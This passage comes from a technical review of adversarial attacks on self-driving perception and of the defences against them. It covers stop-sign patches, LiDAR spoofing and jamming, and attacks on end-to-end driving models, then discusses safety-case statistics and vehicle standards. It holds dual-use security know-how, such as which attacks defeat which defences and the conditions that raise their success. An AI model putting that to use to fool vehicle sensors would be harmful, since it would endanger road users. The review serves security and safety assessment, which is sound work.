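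But memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole commercial result. The one car without memorisation resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that the attacks did fool has it. A simpler explanation for most of the 28 null results is that the attacks didn't transfer to the commercial systems.

Test speed also matters. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave the car much more time to recognise a sign than it would have in traffic. Suppose a car detects signs from 30 m and needs one second to memorise them. At 5 mph it has about 13 chances to do so, and an attack with f = 90% hides the sign in 24% of approaches. At 30 mph it has only 2.2 chances, and the same attack hides the sign in 79% of approaches. Some of the attacks that failed on the rooftop car park might work at normal speeds.

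The hiding formula also measures what the car displays, not whether it can stop. It counts the attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at 5 m, which is too late for a vehicle that brakes by itself at 25 mph. Excluding distances under 10 m raises RP2's success at 25 mph from about 11% to 43%, again assuming that memorisation takes one second.

### Why frames are not coin tosses

Suppose a car remembers a sign once it detects it in a single frame, the sign is in view for 20 frames, and the attack's success in each frame is independent of the others. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames then succeeds in only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of approaches. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign in just 10% of frames succeeds in 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

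Both figures assume that the frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. In the extreme case, the attack succeeds in all 20 frames or in none, and the success rates are 90% for hiding and 10% for inventing. If the frames behave like four independent groups of five, the rates are 66% and 34%.

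| Relation between the 20 frames | Hiding, 90% per frame | Inventing, 10% per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four independent groups | 66% | 34% |
| All the same | 90% | 10% |

Correlation between frames therefore makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely to. Wang and colleagues account for some of this correlation in their formulas by treating all frames within the time t as one chance, but they assume that successive chances are independent. Their road tests suggest that correlation can be much stronger. In all 30 combinations, the three drives gave the same result, as expected if success depends mainly on whether a particular pattern fools a particular car.

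The simulated stop-sign study also has this weakness, because it apparently deleted each detection independently. At 20 to 25 m, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 62% of frames. If those misses are independent, the chance that YOLOv3 misses the sign in all of six given frames, enough to delete its track under Apollo's settings, is 6%. If the misses occur together, the chance can be as high as 62%. The simulation may therefore have underestimated how often the original attacks would work on a road.

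### Are detectors that read several frames harder to fool?

Some detectors combine several frames before producing boxes. BEVDet4D, for example, stores the previous frame's bird's-eye-view features and adds them to the current frame's. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) compared BEVDet4D with BEVDet, which reads one frame at a time, by putting digital patches on cars and pedestrians in images from the CARLA simulator. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 1.

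| Detector and attack | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, no attack | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet, attacked | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D, only the last frame attacked | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D, all frames attacked | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reading an earlier, clean frame preserved much of BEVDet4D's accuracy when only the last frame contained the patch, but earlier frames gave no protection when they contained it too. A printed patch appears in every frame in which the camera can see it, so the last row is the relevant one for a physical attack. Using earlier frames therefore protects mainly against an attacker who edits or disturbs single frames. The amount of protection is uncertain because the study gives no score for BEVDet4D without an attack.

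A longer memory didn't solve the problem either. BEVFormer keeps a running record of earlier features, but images that Xie and colleagues had altered to fool BEVDet4D lowered BEVFormer's mAP from 0.24 to 0.07 for cars and from 0.13 to 0.03 for pedestrians.

They also demonstrated a crash in CARLA. Their planner accelerates to 16 m/s if the detector finds nothing within 20 m, and otherwise matches the speed of the car ahead. The vehicle accelerated into the car ahead when that car carried a patch and an adversarial object, but they report no crash rate. This shows that a missed car can cause a crash when nothing filters the detector's errors, though they deliberately kept the planner simple so that those errors would affect the driving.

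Pasting the patch into each camera image at four calculated corners may also have helped the attack. *ALLUDE* (2026), which presents a simulation framework for such tests, warns that errors of a couple of pixels in the corners can make a pasted patch look drastically different from one frame to the next. A real patch keeps the same appearance, so pasting can overestimate an attack's strength. *ALLUDE* instead renders the altered object inside the simulated scene.

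### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end model computes a path or steering and braking commands directly from sensor data. It doesn't need a separate tracker with fixed values of H and R, so it may lack the protection described above.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop drives along a 1,130 m route in CARLA. The attacks altered only the camera images, either in every frame or at regular intervals. One attack reproduces the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference produces. Neither requires access to the model.

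The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The table gives the scores for blur and for the strongest interference.

| Frames attacked | Transfuser, blur | Interfuser, blur | Transfuser, strips | Interfuser, strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 | 100 | 74.2 |
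| Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 | 21.6 | 100 |
| Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 | 100 | 12.6 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 60.0 |

Blurring every 11th frame, or about two frames per second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36. Given the penalties, that score means it finished the route but hit two other vehicles. Isolated bad frames can therefore cause driving failures in an end-to-end model if they keep recurring.

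The strip results are harder to explain. Transfuser drove perfectly when every fourth frame had strips, but hit three vehicles when only every 11th frame did. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether a strip happens to cover something important. The test used a single route and one collision lowers the score by 40%, so chance probably accounts for much of the pattern. The blur results are more consistent, with both models doing worse as more frames were blurred.

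A low score also doesn't always mean a crash. With strong strips in every frame, Transfuser stopped making progress after about 3 m, or 0.26% of the route, and committed no offences. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to an additional controller that applies safety rules to the model's output.

Patches have produced less consistent damage in end-to-end models. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a patch on four planning models using recorded drives from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths. On one drive, the attack had a 100% success rate on all four models, and the collision rate doubled from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of them. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate on one model but left its collision rate unchanged, so this success rate is a poor measure of danger. Over the full set of drives, the patch raised the collision rate of GTRS-Dense, one of the two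 models whose rate had doubled, by at most 3.7%. Digital attacks degraded the same model's performance much more, so its resistance to the patch doesn't mean it is robust in general.

### How long the error has to last

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly how the time an attack stays in view affects driving. The study put a stop-sign pattern, disguised as a red flower, on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians beside the road. A single pedestrian never made the vehicle stop in ten runs. Two standing pedestrians, each wearing half of a larger pattern, also failed to stop it. When the two walked along at about the speed of the car, keeping the pattern in view, the vehicle came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

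They conclude that an attack causes driving failures only if it persists over time and several actors coordinate it. Their preliminary tests contradict the claim that coordination is necessary. The vehicle stopped for the same pattern on an ordinary sign pole much as it would for a real stop sign. It also stopped for a pedestrian whom they had enlarged until the pattern was as big as a sign. A large, motionless pattern can therefore be enough, and coordination mainly made up for the small size of a T-shirt.

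A larger pattern is recognisable from farther away, and therefore for longer. An attack on the road surface has a similar advantage. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which a patch on the road made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

An attacker can also keep the pattern in view by moving it with the victim. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle drives in front of the victim and displays patches that steer the victim towards a destination the attacker chooses. The scenario is no longer static, because the attacker continuously watches how the victim responds and changes the patch accordingly. The attack worked on two end-to-end models in CARLA and on a small physical car.

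Even closed-loop tests do not fully reproduce how other road users react to the vehicle. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds recorded traffic in a simulator, acknowledges that its simulated road users are limited in this way. In real traffic, a driver who sees a car run a stop sign may brake and prevent a collision, and a driver following closely may hit a car that stops for an object that isn't there.

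## Which defences hold up?

Engineers can defend a perception model by training it differently, cleaning its input, checking its output against the physics of light, or changing the sensor. Most published defences stop the attacks their inventors tested, but researchers have tested far fewer against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training is the most common defence for object detectors, according to *LipSSD* (2026). It replaces the ordinary training problem with a min-max problem:

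min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD searches for the change δ to each training image x that raises the loss most within the perturbation budget. The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image. These searches make training take longer, but they don't slow the finished model.

Adversarial training mainly protects a detector against the attacks used in training. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLO detector on stop signs bearing adversarial patches. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced the object. The success rate of SysAdv, the stop-sign attack designed around braking distance, fell from 73% to 19%. But rectangular patches on people still succeeded in 68% of images, almost as often as before, and the success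 rate of square patches rose from 59% to 65%.

Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. In this test, mAP fell from 56.2 to 53.9. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports that earlier training schemes for detectors lost accuracy too. The paper also describes an alternative, RobustDet, which estimates whether an image has been altered and uses different weights depending on the result. RobustDet scored higher than two of those schemes on clean and attacked images, but attacks still lowered its mAP.

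*IPG* (2025) limits the loss of clean accuracy by training on equal numbers of clean and patched images, and describes the remaining loss as acceptable. Segmentation models trained on a similar mix also kept most of their clean accuracy, but strong attacks later reduced their accuracy to zero. Those attacks could change every pixel, so patches may not have the same effect. *SABER* trained a BEVDet model on data in which only 10% of the images were attacked, and the model was still fooled by an adversarial object computed on a BEVDet model without this training.

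Training detectors on spoofed examples has worked poorly against LiDAR spoofing. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* added two fake cars of 60 points each to every KITTI training scan. Attack success fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, while average precision for the hardest real cars dropped by over 10%. A fake car can have the same points as a half-hidden real one, so the detectors apparently became less likely to detect either.

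### The 2025 re-evaluation

Chen and colleagues compared several defences on the two models they had attacked, a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector and the OpenPilot model that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Randomisation resizes or pads the image or adds noise. Diffusion repair uses a generative model to reconstruct a clean image. In the table, a negative distance error means that the model underestimated the distance to the car.

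| Defence | Stop-sign mAP under FGSM | Distance error under Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Distance error under Auto-PGD, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 34.5 m | 8.5 m |
| Median blurring | 85.5 | 25.6 m | 2.2 m |
| Randomisation | 75.6 | 5.0 m | −21.3 m |
| Training on mixed attacks | 88.6 | 5.8 m | 1.5 m |
| Diffusion repair | 97.8 | 5.0 m | −3.8 m |

Randomisation helped at close range but caused a new error farther away. With mild Gaussian noise, the undefended model's average error at 60 to 80 m was only 0.1 m. Randomisation made the car appear 24 m too close, which could cause a driver-assistance system to brake for no reason.

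Training on one attack sometimes made another more effective. The stop-sign detector trained on RP2 stickers had an mAP of 40.8 under FGSM, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector. Training on a mixture of four attacks avoided this, but under Auto-PGD the detector still scored 87.9, compared with 95.1 without any defence. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network to produce similar features for different versions of an image, helped only modestly, with an mAP of 76 to 80 under FGSM.

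Chen and colleagues conclude that mixed training harms distance estimates at long range. Their main evidence is an average error of −43 m at distances of 60 to 80 m under Gaussian noise. Under the other three attacks, the same model's average error at that range was below 2 m, so the −43 m figure may be a misprint or the result of a fault in the experiment.

### Finding and removing the patch

Other defences try to remove the attacker's pattern before detection. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) suppresses regions with abrupt changes in brightness. Jedi searches for regions with unusually high entropy, a measure of how irregular the pixels are. SAC finds the patch with a segmentation network and covers it. Wu and colleagues tested all three, along with JPEG compression, against patches computed on the undefended detector. The table gives attack success in per cent.

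| Patch | No defence | JPEG | LGS | SAC | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SysAdv on stop sign | 72.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 |
| Smooth SysAdv on stop sign | 37.5 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 |
| Square, on person | 58.7 | 56.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 |
| Rectangle, on person | 68.5 | 67.4 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Fixed position, on car | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 |

SAC worked well against square patches on people but had no measurable effect on the stop-sign attacks, probably because it failed to find those patches. Smoothing the SysAdv pattern made it less effective against an undefended detector, but LGS and Jedi then made the smoothed pattern more effective. These defences assume that patches look a certain way, and an attacker can avoid them by choosing a different shape or texture.

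Filtering a LiDAR scan has similar limits. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception* adapted two image defences to Apollo, but neither could stop spoofing without lowering Apollo's accuracy when it was not under attack. Flooding is even harder to filter out. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* tried two standard filters that delete isolated points. The filters removed some of the noise but recovered no objects, because the real points were no longer in the scan.

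### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search. If a defence D cleans the image before detection, the attacker solves

maximise over δ: E[ L( f(D_z(x + δ)), y ) ]

where z represents any random choices that the defence makes. The attacker does not need to know z in advance and can average over many draws, as EOT averages over camera angles. If D has no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation during the search.

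A defence may stop existing patches only because nobody designed them to beat it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) notes that attackers who adapt to the defence have broken many patch defences for image classifiers. Chen and colleagues appear to have tested their retrained models on stored attack images without computing new attacks, so even their best results give little evidence of how the models would perform against an attacker who knows the defence.

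Wu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on AdROD, their own defence. For each frame, a small network turns random numbers into ten slightly different versions of the detector. Each version receives the image with pixels shuffled within 4 × 4 blocks, in an order it has learned to interpret. AdROD keeps high-confidence detections and the lower-confidence ones that vary most across the ten versions, since a patch seldom fools them all equally.

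AdROD reduced SysAdv's success on stop signs from 72.8% to 19.5% when the patches were computed on the ordinary detector. An attacker who could generate detectors the same way, but did not know the random numbers, reached 25.7% by optimising against two such detectors. With ten, success dropped to 15.3%. Wu and colleagues explain that it is harder to find a patch that hides a sign from more detectors. But ten detectors represent AdROD more accurately than two, so a good search should have done better with ten. Success against the undefended detector also fell, from 62% to 22%, which suggests that the optimisation stopped too early. An informed attacker can therefore achieve at least 25.7%.

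AdROD's physical results also varied between cameras. In the team's outdoor test, a printed SysAdv patch succeeded against AdROD in an average of 2.5% of frames as the camera approached from 20 m. In a separate vehicle security challenge, with a wide-angle camera on a car moving at 20 km/h, two versions of the patch succeeded in 22% and 31% of frames, compared with 72% and 76% without a defence.

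### Masking with a proof

ObjectSeeker proves that a single patch cannot hide certain objects, so it does not rely on guesses about future attacks. It works without information about the patch's size, shape or position.

The software draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. For each line, it blanks one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse, which gives 120 masked images. If the whole patch is to the left of a line, blanking that side removes the patch, so the attacker has no influence over what the detector finds on the right.

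One car can appear in dozens of the masked images, often partly cut off, so the software must remove duplicate boxes. It runs the detector on the full image and discards a masked-image box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a full-image box of the same class. If a patch has hidden the car in the full image, the masked-image boxes remain, and the software merges those that overlap.

An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a false box in the full image that causes the software to discard the correct one. The proof allows for that. Suppose a patch-free masked image gives a box of area m, of which an area o lies outside the real object, and the object's own area is g. Any box that causes its removal contains more than 0.6m of it, and therefore covers more than this share of the object:

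(0.6m − o) / g

If the masked-image box covers exactly half of a car and nothing else, the result is 0.3, so the final output must include a car box that covers more than 30% of the car. Xiang and colleagues certify an object if they can find a suitable box for every possible patch position. The guarantee holds for any printed pattern, even one computed with full knowledge of the defence.

The table gives the percentage of objects that Xiang and colleagues could certify against one square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the detectors to find 80% of objects in VOC and 60% in COCO without an attack, so those are the highest possible scores. Both datasets consist of ordinary photographs.

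| Detector and dataset | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, VOC | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| Swin, COCO | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

Most physical attacks put the patch on the object, and in that case the certificate covers fewer than a quarter of objects. Part of the reason is that a patch covering 1% of the image can be larger than the object. In a Cityscapes-sized image, a square patch of that size is about 145 pixels wide. With the earlier example camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign is that wide at about 5 m, so the patch could completely cover a sign farther away. Larger patches lower the share of objects covered further, but barely change it for objects that the patch doesn't touch.

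A second patch also weakens ObjectSeeker, because its masks must remove both. With two patches of 0.5% each, it certified 5.1% of objects with patches on them. This figure is an estimate rather than a full proof, because the test used 200 images and only a sample of the possible patch positions.

The guarantee is fairly weak. By default, any box that overlaps the object satisfies it, even an oversized one, so the planner could receive a badly wrong position or size. The certificate also does not cover appearing attacks. In Wu and colleagues' test, ObjectSeeker reduced SysAdv's success only from 72.8% to 65.1%. This result is consistent with the proof, because most objects with a patch on them have no certificate and the test also counted badly placed boxes as attack successes.

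### Checking for empty space

A LiDAR scan also shows where space is empty. If a beam returns from a wall 30 m away, nothing solid can be in its path before the wall. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception* uses this fact in CARLO, a defence that checks whether a detected car blocks the beams as a real one would.

CARLO first calculates what share of the LiDAR points in the direction of the predicted box lie behind it. A real car blocks most of the beams, while a fake car made of 60 points lets many reach the background. This check takes about 5 ms per vehicle. If the result is unclear, CARLO divides the box into 25 cm cubes and counts how many the beams have crossed. The second check takes about 100 ms, but few vehicles need it, so the average is 8.5 ms.

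In tests with fake cars 5 to 8 m ahead, made from up to 200 points, the CARLO defence reduced attack success to an average of 5.5%. For the largest attacks, success fell from over 95% to below 9.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars CARLO rejected were fake, and the few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 m away. An adaptive attack that tried to shrink the predicted box also failed, but it could only move and reshape the pattern of false points as a whole.

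Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack later got past CARLO almost every time by placing false points in line with a real car. When the false car is behind the real one, the real car blocks the beams, so few cross the space the false car is supposed to fill. The attack also defeated SVF, a detector design from the CARLO team that makes more use of the scan's front view. SVF had reduced the success rate of ordinary spoofing to 2.3%. ShadowCatcher, which looks for the empty "shadow" behind an object, performed poorly at both detecting the attack and accepting real objects.

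More powerful lasers probably weaken CARLO too. CARLO assumes that the attacker can add at most 200 points, but later equipment injected more than 6,000 into an older sensor. If a false echo replaces the real one in every beam that would hit the fake car if the car were real, no points remain behind the car and it looks solid.

*Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023) points out that most earlier defences were designed for specific appearing attacks. Its defence divides each detected box into small vertical columns, uses the points in each column to predict whether it belongs to a real object, and takes a majority vote. Like CARLO, it can reject a phantom but cannot restore a pedestrian whose points are missing.

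### Protecting the sensor's signal

Flooding can defeat pulse signatures based only on timing, because some pairs of false pulses have the right gap by chance. The chip presented in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* therefore randomises both the gap between its two pulses and their relative strength. It accepts a pair only if

|Δt̂ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r̂ − r| ≤ ε

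where Δt is the gap and r the ratio of the two strengths. The symbols with hats are the measured values, and τ and ε are the allowed errors. Distance and reflection weaken both pulses equally, so a real echo keeps its ratio.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, no measurements survived flooding without the defence, and 73% survived with it. This should be enough to detect the pedestrian if the losses are spread evenly, since earlier road tests suggested that about 95% of a pedestrian's points must disappear to hide the pedestrian completely. But the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, so the chip did not authenticate the pulses live. The team tested only the ordinary flooding attack, not the concentrated version that had already defeated timing signatures.

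*Neural Reconstruction* instead presents a network, PULSAR-Net, that repairs the scan after an attack. The network uses the full waveform, a record of all the light that arrives after each pulse. A LiDAR normally picks one peak from this record and discards the rest. Many sensors fire several lasers at once, and the real echoes arrive at different times because each laser hits something different. The attacker's wide beam reaches all the receivers at the same moment. PULSAR-Net uses this difference in timing to find and delete the attack pulses, then takes the strongest remaining peak.

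The team trained the defence on simulated attacks and tested it on a LiDAR developed with a major supplier, using 700 frames with 3,106 labelled vehicles. Jamming reduced the CenterPoint detector's mAP to almost zero. In stationary tests, the defence restored mAP to 69.4, slightly above the 67.1 measured without an attack, and recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles. In drives at up to 30.5 km/h, it recovered 73% and raised mAP from 0.2 to 63.1. The team had no unjammed recordings of those drives, so some of the remaining 27% may be vehicles that the detector would have missed anyway.

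These are the best results so far against flooding, but the road tests did not include an attack designed to fool PULSAR-Net. Most current cars also could not use the method because, as *D-SLAMSpoof* notes, commercial LiDARs usually do not give software access to the raw signal. In simulation, the repair recovered 68% of nuScenes points when the sensor fired one laser at a time, compared with 86% when it fired five.

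### What protection costs

Wu and colleagues measured the camera defences on the same detector. Processing times are relative to the undefended detector, which takes about 15 ms per image on a computer designed for vehicles and robots.

| Defence | Clean mAP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 53.9 | 1 |
| LGS | 47.2 | 1.1 |
| SAC | 55.8 | 5.6 |
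| JPEG | 53.7 | 6.7 |
| AdROD, always on | 54.1 | 13.1 |
| ObjectSeeker | 55.7 | 96.6 |

ObjectSeeker reduces accuracy only slightly but would take about 1.4 seconds per image on that computer. A car at 30 mph travels 19 m in that time, more than its 15 m hard-braking distance. Xiang and colleagues reached 25 images per second, but they used eight graphics cards and other optimisations. In the 2025 re-evaluation, diffusion repair took one to two seconds per image, which is also too slow for driving at present, while the simple filters took about 20 ms.

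The LiDAR defences are faster. PULSAR-Net processes nearly 32 scans per second, though on a powerful desktop graphics card. CARLO takes 8.5 ms per vehicle, or 170 ms for a scene with 20 vehicles if it checks them one at a time.

AdROD also has an on-demand mode that takes only 3% longer than the undefended detector in normal driving. It starts the additional detectors when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, and processing then takes about five times as long as normal. In the outdoor stop-sign test, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against this mode, compared with 2.5% against the always-on version. The on-demand mode can't help if a patch hides the sign from the start, because a sign that was never tracked can't trigger the additional detectors.

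## How should single-frame failures count in a safety assessment?

An adversarial test can provide evidence that a failure exists, that it is likely to happen on the road, or that it would be dangerous. Fooling a detector on one frame proves only that the failure exists. A safety assessment also needs to establish how likely and how dangerous the failure is, because a failure adds little risk if cars almost never encounter it or if it doesn't change how they drive.

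Suppose q is the distribution of scenes that a vehicle actually meets, and h(x) is 1 if perception fails on scene x and 0 if it doesn't. A worst-case search and a failure rate are then different quantities:

Search: max over x of h(x)

Failure rate: E[ h(x) ], with x drawn from q

The maximum equals 1 if even one failing scene exists, whether the vehicle meets such scenes once in ten frames or once in ten billion. Searching harder finds more failing scenes but doesn't measure how often the vehicle meets them. A search that finds none proves even less, because it may have been too weak to find them.

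For ordinary scenes, testers can use a search for failures to estimate how often failures occur in real driving. Ding and colleagues list importance sampling as one method, which tests difficult scenes more often than they occur and then weights each result to correct for this. Suppose pedestrians in front of a low sun make up 20% of the test scenes but 0.01% of real ones, and the detector misses half of them. These misses affect 10% of the test scenes but only 0.005% of real scenes. Ding and colleagues add that more simulation runs reduce only the sampling error. If the 0.01% figure is wrong, more runs will not correct the estimate.

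Computed patches have no natural frequency to use in this calculation, because how often cars encounter them depends on how many people decide to make them. That number could change quickly after someone publishes a pattern that works.

### From an attack to a failure rate

A rough estimate is still possible if the assumptions are explicit. Suppose cars meet one doctored sign every 10 million km, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the attack works in 2 of 30 cases, as in the tests on commercial cars. Over a billion km, the cars would meet 100 doctored signs, and the attack would add about 7 failures (100 × 2/30).

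The success rate of 2 in 30 is uncertain. Even for a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.8% to 22%, or between 1 and 22 failures per billion km, and the 30 cases were not a random sample. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, for which two of six attacks worked. If every doctored sign used one of those six attacks at random, that car would have about 33 failures per billion km and the other cars none. If attackers knew which attacks worked and used only those, that car would have 100 failures per billion km.

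The danger of each failure matters at least as much. US roads have roughly seven deaths per billion km. If one failure in ten killed somebody, seven failures over that distance would add 0.7 deaths, or about 10%, but if one in a thousand did, they would add only 0.1%. The frame-level test doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

### What a few runs prove

Tests of a whole vehicle usually consist of a few runs, so a result of "no failures" needs a confidence bound. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

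p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If n runs produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. The simulated stop-sign study made ten runs at each speed, so finding no violations at a given speed is still consistent with a true rate of up to 26%. Combining the three speeds gives 30 runs and a bound of about 10%, but only if the rate is the same at all three. That is unlikely, because the braking distance at 35 mph is about twice that at 25 mph.

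A repeated run adds information only if its result could have been different. In the tests on commercial cars, all three drives past a given sign gave the same result, so the 90 drives provided at most 30 independent results. If the outcome depended only on the car and the type of sign, there were five independent results, and five results without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

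The same arithmetic applies to attacks that succeed in every trial. Apollo hit an adversarial traffic cone in 100 of 100 simulated drives, which puts the true crash rate at at least 97%. The result is strong evidence of danger in the simulated scene, but it does not show how often a car would meet such a cone.

Ordinary driving cannot provide enough evidence either. To show at 95% confidence that a type of failure happens fewer than seven times per billion km, a fleet would have to drive about 430 million km without one such failure. Li and colleagues cite a Waymo figure of one accident per 210,000 km. At that rate, the fleet would have about 2,000 other accidents over the same distance. They also consider company safety reports biased, because the vehicles mostly drive through common, simple scenes.

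### Scores that reflect consequences

Testers can rank failures by danger before running the whole vehicle. One way is to give the planner the correct list of objects and then the detector's list, and measure how much its plan changes. A missed car matters a lot if the planner would have braked for it, but very little if it is parked on the far side of the street.

In ten separate hypothetical scenes, the vehicle drives at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) with a stopped car 20 m ahead and nine parked cars well away from its path. The detector normally finds all 100 cars and reports nothing else. To stop before reaching the car ahead, the vehicle must brake at v²/(2d) = 13.4²/(2 × 20) ≈ 4.5 m/s². The table compares the mAP (here the AP for cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.7) with the braking that the planner would choose.

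| Attack | mAP | Planned braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4.5 m/s² |
| Hides the car ahead in every scene | 90 | 0 |
| Hides two parked cars in every scene | 80 | 4.5 m/s² |
| Moves every box 1 m farther away | 0 | 4.3 m/s² |

Moving the bounding boxes lowers mAP the most, and hiding the car ahead lowers it the least. But hiding the car ahead affects planned braking by far the most, followed by moving the boxes, while hiding parked cars has no effect on it. A vehicle that never detects the car ahead hits it at full speed, while one that places it a metre too far away brakes slightly too gently and can correct this as it gets closer.

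Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a more general score in 2020, the planner KL-divergence (PKL). It uses a planner that gives a probability to each position a where the vehicle might be at each future time k:

PKL = Σ_k Σ_a p_k(a) · log( p_k(a) / p̂_k(a) )

Here p_k comes from the correct list of objects and p̂_k from the detector's list. PKL is zero if both lists lead to the same plan. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one future time and the planner chooses only between braking and continuing. With the correct list, it gives braking a probability of 99%. If the car ahead is hidden, that probability falls to 2%, and PKL is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.02) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.98) ≈ 3.8. Hiding two parked cars instead doesn't change the plan, so PKL is zero.

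PKL measures how much the plan changes, which is not quite the same as harm. If a phantom car raises the probability of braking from 1% to 98%, PKL is also 3.8, although braking unnecessarily is usually less dangerous than driving into a car. The score also depends on the planner. If the planner would have ignored a pedestrian anyway, missing that pedestrian adds nothing to the score. PKL also doesn't show whether the error lasts long enough to get past a tracker.

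Closed-loop tests can measure consequences more directly. Li and colleagues group the measures into safety (such as the collision rate), functionality (such as the share of the route completed) and etiquette (such as average acceleration). Crashes are rare even in simulation, so testers also use warning signs that precede them. The European Commission reported a test of two such indicators in October 2026, according to a document listed on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The test used recorded drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time-to-collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. An AUC of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and normal drive, the indicator rates the crash as riskier about 88% of the time.

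### What the standards ask for

Different vehicle standards cover different causes of hazards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. A typical example is a camera that misses a pedestrian in glare. Manufacturers following the standard look for unknown hazardous scenarios and reduce the risk from known ones. Searching ordinary scenes for failures fits this process well, because each failure found makes an unknown scenario known.

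ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so the standard that covers a missed stop sign depends on what caused the failure. ISO 21448 applies if the cause was dirt on the sign, while ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, applies if it was an attacker's sticker. Engineers who keep the two processes separate could easily overlook that both failures come from the same weakness.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, manufacturers can assess the risk of an attack without knowing how often it occurs. They rate how feasible the attack is and how much harm it could do, then combine the two ratings. One way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the system that the attack needs, and how much opportunity the attacker has to carry it out. For example, an attack that uses a printed poster needs little equipment, but if it is a white-box attack, it also needs detailed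 knowledge of the model. A paper that reports only the success rate omits most of the information needed to rate feasibility this way.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it. Manufacturers must identify and reduce the risks to each vehicle type, including threats listed in the regulation. The list mentions manipulating the information a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The regulation does not specify a test that uses patches or false LiDAR points.

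ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and links errors in a model's output to vehicle-level hazards. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. It does not set a pass mark for perception. In a safety case, an adversarial test is one piece of evidence, and the manufacturer has to explain which claim it supports or weakens.

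### The rules in December 2026

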